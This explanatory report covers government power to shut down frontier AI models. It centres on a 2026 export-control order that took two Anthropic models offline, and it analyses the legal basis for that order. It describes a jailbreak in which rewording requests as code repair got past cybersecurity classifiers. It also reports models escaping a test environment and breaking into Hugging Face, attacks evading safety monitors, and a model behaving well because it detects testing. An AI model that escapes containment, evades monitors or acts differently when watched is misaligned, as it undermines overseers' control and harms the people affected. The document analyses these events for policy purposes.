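# Government power to shut down frontier AI models, and the risk of its political misuse against companies

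## What it means for a government to order an AI model offline

A shutdown order is a binding government instruction to a company to restrict, suspend or withdraw an AI model. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent such an order to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Anthropic switched off two of its newest models for every customer in the world. Over the next five months, members of Congress, the governor of California and Anthropic each proposed a plan for when a government should be able to issue one. Supporters of this power argue that a government may need to stop a dangerous model faster than a company or a court would. Critics answer that officials could use it to punish or pressure a company they are in a dispute with.

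### Frontier models

The orders at issue concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper on what developers should do when a model proves dangerous after release, uses a definition from Anderljung and colleagues. It covers highly capable models that there is good reason to believe could pose severe risks to public safety. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that a binding rule would need a much more precise definition.

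Lawmakers have mostly used measurable thresholds to decide which AI models their rules cover. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) gives two examples based on training computation. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10^26. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the US House of Representatives, uses monetary thresholds. It covers systems whose developers used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and only companies that took in at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year.

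Toh and Jain call training computation a coarse measure, because its relationship to capability changes as training methods become more efficient. Still, a company can work out in advance whether it falls above or below a computation threshold. That is harder under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order that President Trump signed on June 2. The order has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar work. A capability test probably tracks danger better than a cost figure does, but outsiders cannot check a classified one. The designation has little effect for now, since the framework attached to it is voluntary.

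### Hosted access and published weights

Training a model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers that *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes as the parameters that define the model's behaviour. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model.

Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their frontier models private and sell hosted access. The model runs on servers that the provider owns or rents, which receive a user's request over the internet and send back only the answer. Other companies build products on these models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Because customers never hold the model, the provider can withdraw it by no longer answering requests. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the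 US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the June letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. Rozenshtein reports that both models were unavailable within hours.

A host can turn a model off, but it also has less drastic controls. Toh and Jain list monitoring use, limiting the rate of requests, investigating abuse, cutting off a customer and updating the safeguards. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses all these controls over that copy. The new holder can run it on private machines, retrain it, strip out its safeguards and pass it on without the developer's knowledge. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an openly published model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a 2026 paper on open-weight models, therefore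 treats publication as irreversible. A government could order a developer to take down the download page, but copies already downloaded would still work.

The largest open models, however, need a good deal of hardware and expertise to run, which is why *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) places the risk of their misuse mainly with well-resourced actors. A government might therefore still find some of the data centres involved. But it would have to pursue many operators, possibly in many countries, whereas it could order a hosted model offline with one letter to one company. The drafters of California's plan for a shutdown power accept that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

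So in practice, a shutdown order is a tool against hosted models. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put capable open models less than one year behind them.

### From blocking a user to withdrawing a model

"Offline" is the extreme case. O'Brien and colleagues wrote their paper for companies, and they wanted developers to have measures short of a full stop, partly so that a developer would not hesitate to act because the only available action was drastic. They called these measures deployment corrections. The drafters of the House bill use the same term, now for things that a company must be able to do and that officials could order. From mildest to most severe, the main options are these:

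1. Block some users. The company cuts off an account, a group of customers or a suspicious pattern of use, and everyone else carries on as before.
2. Disable one capability. The company removes a feature or filters certain answers, which O'Brien and colleagues think would suit a model that helps people design biological or chemical weapons.
3. Reduce computing power. The model stays available but does less work per hour. In one invented scenario in *Deployment Corrections*, political opponents of a small nation's government use a company's model to run a destabilisation campaign, and the company cuts the hourly number of requests for everyone except safety-critical customers such as emergency services.
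4. Suspend the model. Nobody gets an answer, but the company keeps the weights and can restore the service.
5. Withdraw the model from the market. At its furthest this can include destroying the model.

A company can soften several of these steps by moving customers to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, which the House bill lists as a separate measure. The bill also requires a company that receives an emergency order to preserve the model's weights, so even after a complete shutdown the model could be examined and, if the order proved mistaken, switched back on. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a harsher power that would let a new federal department order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative, as Tom's Guide reported in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

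The wording of an order can be a poor guide to its severity. On paper, the June order was at the mild end of the range, because it barred only foreign nationals from two models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its customers by nationality, and Rozenshtein describes the practical effect as a global kill switch. *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, from UA.News, reports that the California plan would require officials to choose the least restrictive measure. That rule will protect a company only if somebody asks beforehand what the measure would do in practice.

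### Blocking a release and recalling a model

A government can act before a company releases a model or after people have started to use it. Before release, officials have test results to go on and no customer depends on the product. A mistaken block at this stage mainly hurts the developer, which loses time against its competitors, and customers, who have to wait. Under the June 2 executive order, which covers this stage, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorize a mandatory licence, so the White House did not claim a power to block anything in that order. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, nonetheless called it a major shift for an administration that had mostly left the industry alone.

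Recalling a model disrupts more people, and more severely, than blocking it before release. By the time of a recall, companies have built the model into their own products, some of which may run in hospitals or power networks. Anthropic stressed this difference in a June statement. It endorsed a government ability to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process, but objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over what it called a narrow flaw. The distinction is valid, even though Anthropic has a commercial interest in making it.

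A power to block releases may not be enough. O'Brien and colleagues give several reasons why dangers surface late: testers cannot anticipate every use, a model may behave well because it has detected that it is being tested, and outsiders keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release, for instance by connecting it to new tools. A government that can only block releases will therefore sometimes allow a hosted model that it later wants to stop. For open-weight models, however, an order can be fully effective only before the weights are published.

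Some dangerous models are neither awaiting release nor on the market, because their developers use them only internally. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them still unreleased, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. There was no release for a government to block, and the unreleased model was not on the market to be recalled.

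### Three meanings of "kill switch"

Writers on this subject use "kill switch" to mean a company's technical ability to stop its own model, a government's legal authority to order the company to stop it, or the physical means of stopping the model even without the company's cooperation. A country can have any one of these without the others.

Shutting down a large AI system is not technically trivial, because it runs across many machines at once. As Axios put it in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, there is no single plug to pull. The company also has to notice that something is wrong before it can use an off switch. OpenAI rebuilt its response system after the Hugging Face incident. An AI monitor now reads the written reasoning of the company's agents and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Anthropic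 has concentrated on testing whether its monitors notice sabotage. It reported that half of 40 simulated attacks escaped the monitor in all ten trials, and that the monitor caught only eight every time. Those attacks were designed to be hard to catch, so the results are weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect ordinary misbehaviour.

Legal authority determines who may order a model offline and what they must find first. In June the Commerce Department acted under export controls, which require a licence before certain technology goes to foreign countries or persons. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the authority to the Secretary of Homeland Security, but the bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). California has no such power yet. Its advisers recommend one that would apply when a company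 refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, as CalMatters reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Neither plan would let the government shut a model down directly. Under the House bill, Homeland Security would get no direct access to developers' servers, according to an Anadolu Agency explainer. The company would have to carry out the order itself or face fines of up to $20 million a day.

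A government could use physical means to take a model offline without the company's consent. Officials, or a cloud provider acting on their instructions, could cut power to the servers. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid operating licence, which would let whoever issues the licences cut off a system's computing power. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist, but that the think tank considers them too easy to circumvent, and that countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate for the scheme to work.

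The risk of political misuse depends heavily on how a model is shut down. When a company maintains its own good off switch, officials gain no new power over it. Legal authority to order a shutdown does give them new power, but the company still has to carry out the order, and it can at least publish its objections and go to court. If officials could stop the chips themselves, they could shut down a model before having to defend the decision. Because physical controls would not need the developer's cooperation, they also appeal to people who worry that a developer will not or cannot stop its own system.

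### Two errors

A shutdown power can go wrong if officials give the order too late, never give it, or give it without good cause or for a bad motive.

Companies may be late to pull their own models for ordinary reasons. A company that does so risks damaging its reputation, losing revenue and perhaps being sued, and O'Brien and colleagues add that a cautious firm may lose ground to a careless one. Detection is also slow. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models got into Hugging Face, which implies that the monitoring it had at the time did not give that warning.

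An unjustified order may be an honest mistake, as when officials misread a technical report. It may also be selective enforcement, in which officials apply a rule to one company but not to others in the same position, or retaliation for something the company said. These can look identical from outside. The parties to the June dispute disagree about whether the order was an error or leaving the model online would have been one. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix a grave hole in one model's safeguards. Anthropic described minor, already known vulnerabilities that other companies' models could also find.

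Rules that prevent wrongful shutdowns tend to make it harder to halt a dangerous model in time. Anthropic's draft bill, as Truthout described it in *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, would let only federal judges halt a model, and only for an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people. Officials would find it hard to use that law against a company they dislike, but it might also delay them in a real emergency. Orders that take effect immediately and are reviewed afterwards allow a faster response but are easier to misuse. Failing to halt a dangerous model is also harder to repair than halting a safe one, because nobody can recall weights that have escaped, while a company can restore a wrongly suspended model, though its customers may have left by then.

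### Timeline of 2026

- Before June: The Pentagon broke with Anthropic, and the government tried to brand the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that can exclude a supplier from federal contracts.
- June 2: President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary government access to frontier models before their release.
- June 12: The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.
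- July 21: OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test.
- July 23: Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.
- September 23: Senator Sanders announced his bill with Representative Casar to ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal AI department.
- Autumn: Politico revealed Anthropic's draft bill, which would leave the decision to halt a model to federal judges.
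- November 18: Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for a Californian emergency shutdown power, in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

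## The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Fable 5 was the version for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its invitation-only programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how smaller AI systems, called classifiers, checked each exchange with Fable 5 and blocked cybersecurity requests that were dangerous or ambiguous. The order came three days after the release, following a report of a flaw in these safeguards.

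### June 11 and 12

The report came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak while testing Fable 5 after its launch, and told Anthropic. It says that on Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call on another subject, and they sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Its sources said Jassy was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models, not only Anthropic's. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

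Accounts of that Friday differ. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued his case to Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other senior officials in three calls, according to Digital Today. Lutnick's letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. Fable 5's users had lost access. The Wall Street Journal reported that President Trump had approved the decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

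### What the letter required

The order was put in writing, though some commentary on the case says it was not. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports a US official's confirmation that the Commerce Department had sent a letter. Within four days, both Reuters and Bloomberg had seen copies. Bloomberg quoted the central passage on June 16, in a story that also ran as News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

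Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before it gave any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, because export law treats the release of controlled technology to them as a "deemed export" to their home country. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, set no end date and explained how to apply.

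The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreigners, and any who kept access could have exposed it to prosecution, so it switched both models off for everyone. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, wrote that Anthropic "chose" to do this. That is technically right, but the shutdown can't have surprised the government much, since both sides say officials had already asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 off the market if it would not fix the jailbreak.

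Lutnick gave a different reason in the letter. He cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report published by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg, which had read the same letter, wrote that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions and only cited laws that cover such risks. Both reports can be right if Lutnick named a type of danger but offered no evidence that it existed. Neither agency reports that Lutnick discussed the jailbreak in the letter.

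The government does not normally publish letters of this kind. In a June 18 letter to Lutnick about the order, members of Congress relied on "publicly available accounts" to describe it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

### How the controls ended

Anthropic flew senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and they met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15. By Tuesday the talks had stalled, according to Herrera and Nolan, but they later resumed with different participants. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Tom Brown, another of Anthropic's founders, met Lutnick and other senior officials while Amodei kept his distance, which apparently reduced the friction.

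In a letter on June 26, Lutnick allowed a partial return. Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations, to their foreign employees and to its own. Fable 5 remained restricted. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but the government knew who its users would be. Lutnick wrote in the letter, which Axios reporters saw (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026), that appropriate safeguards against diversion were now in place. He also wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, but did not elaborate. He reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time, and the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

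On June 30, after 18 days, Lutnick withdrew all controls on both models. He cited a new evaluation of the diversion risks in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 on July 1.

What did Anthropic agree to? MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026) sums it up as stronger cybersecurity safeguards and wider cooperation with the government. The details come from Anthropic. It trained a new classifier that, by its own measurement, blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It also made four commitments:

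- Before it releases a model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, it will give designated agencies expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them test both.
- It will quickly notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before it publishes them.
- It will set aside staff and computing power for joint research.
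- It will work with the government and its competitors towards a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic is also drafting a scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They propose to score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. Such a scale would have been useful on June 12, when the two sides had no common measure of severity.

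Anthropic did not describe the four commitments as conditions for lifting the order, and said they partly reflect work it was already doing. The public record shows only that Anthropic blocked the reported technique and promised closer cooperation, and that the government withdrew the controls. It is unclear which promises the government insisted on. On June 30, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials over which other partners, in the United States and abroad, would get Mythos 5, although it no longer needed a licence to supply them.

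### The two accounts

David Sacks published the administration's case on X on June 13, and Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports it at length. Sacks advises the president on science and technology, but he did not claim to have taken part in the calls. He described his account as what he believed to be true after talking with people inside and outside government. Anthropic had made its own case the night before in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Most other details came from anonymous sources on both sides.

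| Disputed point | Administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the jailbreak? | It gave access to what amounts to a cyberweapon. | It was narrow, exposed a few minor flaws that were already known, and gave nothing that other public models did not. |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Amodei declined to fix the jailbreak or pull the model. | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue. It had 90 minutes and no details of the threat. |
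| Had the government cleared the launch? | Anthropic failed to "honor" the executive order of June 2. | The government tested Fable 5 and approved its release. |
| Was Chinese access a reason? | Officials suspected that a China-linked group had reached Mythos. | Officials did not raise this in the talks about the jailbreak. |

### How serious the jailbreak was

Katie Moussouris says she is the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report, according to Techzine. She runs Luta Security and has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity. Anthropic, an interested party, gave her the report and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

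Moussouris found that Fable 5 refused to review insecure code for security problems but agreed to repair it, which required finding the flaws (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). The researchers then did some further manual work to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. An attacker could use the same approach to locate flaws, but Moussouris regards it as ordinary defensive work that any useful model must be able to do. Kahn adds that the technique did not unlock Mythos's notable ability to find several flaws and chain them into a complete attack on its own.

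Anthropic's description of the findings became slightly less favourable to itself. On June 12 it wrote that it had seen a demonstration in which the model identified a small number of minor vulnerabilities. On June 30 it added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. It then reported that all eight other models it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own less capable Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. This is probably the best evidence for Anthropic's position, but Anthropic ran the tests itself, and outsiders would need Amazon's report to check them. Amazon has said it does not share details of its discussions with governments.

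About 100 security professionals, from companies including Nvidia, Adobe and Google, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models are very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that several other models could do what Amazon had got Fable 5 to do. The signatories use rival models in their work, so their letter is good evidence about those models. But if Moussouris was the only outside reader of Amazon's report, the other signatories had not seen it, and the letter is not good evidence about Amazon's findings.

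Part of the government's worry remains unanswered, because officials had reason to care about the model behind the safeguards as well as what this bypass had produced. Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks on which the UK's AI Security Institute tests hacking ability. If a simple rewording got past Fable 5's safeguards, a cleverer one might have got further. Anthropic says its own staff, the US government, the British institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. That is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic also thinks somebody will probably find one eventually.

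The government's technical evidence is the weakest part of the public record. According to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a White House official said the administration had run Amazon's findings past the National Security Agency and felt it had "proof". In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (S&P Global, 2026).

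The coverage cites no published assessment from either agency. CAISI's opinion is known only through Anthropic, which says that the centre's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because Sacks called the original safeguards inadequate. The available evidence favours Anthropic's account of what Amazon's researchers extracted from Fable 5. Whether the safeguards were good enough for a model this capable is a matter of judgement, and the government has not shown how it reached its judgement.

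### Whether Anthropic refused

Even the administration officials who spoke to Politico described something milder than the refusal Sacks alleged. They said that Amodei asked for more time and information and did not commit to pulling the model, and that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A source familiar with the administration's thinking gave a harsher account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), saying that Anthropic's initial position was that it would do nothing because the issue was not real. A source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the issue. All of these accounts are recollections, and most are anonymous.

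It is fairly clear that Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the problem, kept the models online past the deadline, and could not have fixed the problem by then. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), a Financial Times story that ran in The Irish Times, reported security experts' view that a repair would take weeks of research. The whole process took Anthropic more than two weeks. In practice the government was asking Anthropic to withdraw the models, perhaps temporarily. Anthropic could have agreed to that, and one administration source told Axios that a pause would have prevented the order.

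Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the flaw and that any attempt would only make the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been wrong about the fix, if Anthropic's figure of over 99% for the new classifier is right. She was at least partly right about the effect on defenders, since Anthropic admits that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

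### What the government knew before the launch

Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release of Fable 5, Axios reported. People close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested the model and approved it for launch. But a source close to the company had earlier told Axios only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and that the government had not objected. That is weaker than approval, and the difference matters because the June 2 executive order set up a voluntary process in which no agency had to approve anything. This also makes it hard to say what Anthropic would have had to do to "honor" that order.

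The concern about China is better documented. Several weeks before the order, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that were to receive Mythos, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that the company cut off access soon after the government asked. Other reports identified the telecommunications company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

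The administration first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this episode, according to Axios. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. This history makes the concern in Lutnick's letter about diversion to foreign militaries more credible. It also suggests that Sacks's version is incomplete, because he presented the controls as a reluctant response to Anthropic's handling of the jailbreak. Amazon's report may have been the occasion for a step some officials already wanted to take. Anthropic says nobody raised Chinese access in the talks about the jailbreak. If so, it had no chance to answer what may have been the larger concern.

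### Facts read as signs of a political motive

The order covered only Anthropic, which was already in a public feud with the administration over military use of its models. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* pointed out that the order did not cover OpenAI's Daybreak, which also finds and patches vulnerabilities.

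An administration official gave Axios an innocent explanation, saying that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set and that any model at that level would have to go through the administration. This gained some support two weeks later, when OpenAI limited the first release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners at the administration's request. Anthropic was therefore not the only company to face restrictions, though it got an order after a launch, whereas OpenAI got a request before one. The official's explanation also fits Mythos better than Fable 5, because weaker models could apparently match what Amazon found in Fable 5.

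After the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth recalled on X that his department had thrown Anthropic "out of our building — forever", and added that every passing day proved this right. Critics read the post as an admission that the order continued the Pentagon's quarrel with the company. The post shows that Hegseth was pleased, but it is weak evidence of why Lutnick acted. Hegseth did not issue the order, and the officials whom reporters place on the calls with Amodei came from the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the office of the National Cyber Director. Sacks and a White House official both denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. According to US officials and company executives, the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's most advanced models.

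Administration sources also complained to Axios that Anthropic had enlisted a "radical Democrat", meaning Moussouris, and that Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity chief whom Trump had fired, had then celebrated her. Kahn suggests that the choice of Moussouris may have helped bring on the controls. But Axios, his source for the remark, places the episode after the models had gone offline, so her selection probably could not have contributed. Officials could reasonably discount a reviewer whom the company had picked. Her supposed party allegiance is a much worse reason to discount her, and the remark suggests that politics affected how at least some officials received a technical argument.

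In a remark that got less attention, a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that if nobody could make the models proof against jailbreaks, the solution might be an attitude fix, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". A charitable reading is that the administration was relying on voluntary cooperation, which requires trust, and officials felt that Anthropic had already abused theirs by adding organisations to the Mythos list. The remark is still the hardest to explain away, because a company can test whether a classifier blocks a technique but not whether its own attitude is satisfactory. However, this was one anonymous person's view, and the eventual settlement did include a technical fix.

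### Effects on customers, defenders and allies

Most customers lost access only to a new model. 9to5Mac reported that sessions on Fable 5 ended with an error, new sessions ran on Opus 4.8 or the customer's default model, and developers who had built Fable 5 into their products had to switch to another Claude model. Anthropic's figure of hundreds of millions of people more likely refers to those who could have used the model than to those who had, because it was only three days old.

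The effect on security teams is harder to measure. Wingrove and Metz report that about 200 firms, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing in early June. They were using it to find and repair software flaws before attackers could exploit them. But Anthropic had given Mythos 5 itself to only a small number of partners, and the order did not affect its other models, so fewer than 200 firms will have lost access to a model they were using.

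The open letter's signatories called it dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders while adversaries were advancing rapidly. They also argued that other models could do much of the same work. If so, defenders lost less than the first argument implies. None of the coverage reports how many flaws went unrepaired or how many attacks succeeded because of the outage.

Foreign partners probably waited longest to regain access. According to Anthropic, the June 26 approvals went to US organisations, and four days later it was still working to extend access abroad. Many allied governments had already been relying on Mythos to find vulnerabilities in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The European Commission had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models and said it was assessing what the order meant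 for its citizens. Helen Toner, director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, objected that export controls cut off foreign governments just when allies were supposed to use the model for cyber defence. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, called the order "baffling" because the administration had been loosening controls on advanced chip sales to China.

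The political reaction abroad was mostly about dependence. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, wrote that a country that depends on others for its technology can be unplugged overnight. A week before the order, the White House had acted on the same fear in a national security memorandum, which told US agencies to ensure that no company could, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable an AI system their personnel depended on. The Just Security essay points out that the government then compelled Anthropic to cut off allied governments in this way.

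## Whether existing US law allows such an order

Congress has never passed a law that lets officials order an AI model offline. Commerce Secretary Lutnick based the June order on export-control law instead. Rozenshtein judged the legal authority plausible before the letter was public. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a blog essay written after Bloomberg published the letter, calls the order's legal backing novel and uncertain. The disagreement is mostly about whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question.

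### From the statute to the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president broad authority over dual-use exports, meaning exports of things with both civilian and military uses. Unlike earlier export-control statutes it has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations, under which a company has to work out:

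1. Whether the regulations cover the item. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* starts with nearly everything: all items in the United States and all items of US origin anywhere. It then makes exceptions, for instance for published software.
2. Whether the company is exporting the item. Shipping or transmitting it out of the country counts. The regulations also cover transfers between and within foreign countries, and some disclosures to foreigners inside the United States.
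3. Whether the export needs a licence. This usually depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.
4. Whether BIS will grant the licence.

BIS can use an "is informed" letter to impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, even if no published rule would have required a licence. Rozenshtein notes that BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. But a letter can add only the licence requirement. There must still be an item that the regulations cover, and the company must still be exporting it. Flying a crate of chips to Shanghai is clearly the export of an item, but when somebody uses Fable 5 in a web browser, it is not obvious that there is either an item or an export.

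### The two provisions in the letter

The law firm Mayer Brown sets out Lutnick's two legal grounds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, which concerns foreign military intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced these controls in January 2021 with the rule *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*. The current text, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and covers a further group that includes Iran and North Korea. BIS may send a letter if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will be put to military-intelligence use in one of these countries or reach one of their military-intelligence agencies.

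Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The objection is fair, but the omission probably doesn't invalidate the letter, because a risk that the models reach a military-intelligence *user*, such as a Russian military hacker with a Fable 5 account, is also sufficient. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities give such a finding a factual basis.

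The order's geographical reach is harder to defend. Section 744.22 covers a short list of countries, but Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person in the world, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. The government could answer that the rule covers diversion, and that diverted goods pass through a harmless country first. A hostile agency could open an account through a front company in Canada more easily than it could smuggle chips. This is a decent argument for a broad licence requirement, but it is weaker for Anthropic's own foreign employees, whose identities the company knows. Lutnick exempted them from the Mythos 5 restriction two weeks later.

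Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence, but under § 744.22 BIS is supposed to review applications with a presumption of denial, even when the customer is in a friendly country.

Lutnick's other ground was 50 U.S.C. § 4817, the part of the 2018 act on "emerging and foundational technologies". It requires the president first to run a process among several departments, including a period for public comment, to identify technologies that are essential to national security. The Commerce Department then sets controls on the technologies "identified" in this way, and it may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". Congress therefore foresaw letters like Lutnick's, but only for technologies already identified through that process.

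In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed the process. Kessler, the head of BIS, said at his July hearing that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one, S&P Global reported. He may well be right about "is informed" letters in general, but his answer does not justify using § 4817, which requires interagency work before the letter to determine which technologies it may cover. Unless the Commerce Department can point to an earlier identification of frontier models, the order must rest on § 744.22 alone.

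### A prompt from Ohio

Suppose an Indian software engineer working in Columbus, Ohio, on a temporary visa asks Fable 5 why her program keeps crashing. Her laptop sends the question to a server in Virginia, which sends back the model's reply, so nothing leaves the United States.

Under the June order, Anthropic would have needed a licence to answer the engineer. She is a "foreign person" because she is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident (green card holder). Since nothing crossed a border, the government has to rely on the deemed-export rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* applies that rule to the release of "technology" or source code, the human-readable text of a program, to a foreign person in the United States. The release would count as an export to India, her country of citizenship. India is not among the countries named in § 744.22, so the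 government would also have to argue that whatever she received might be diverted to one that is.

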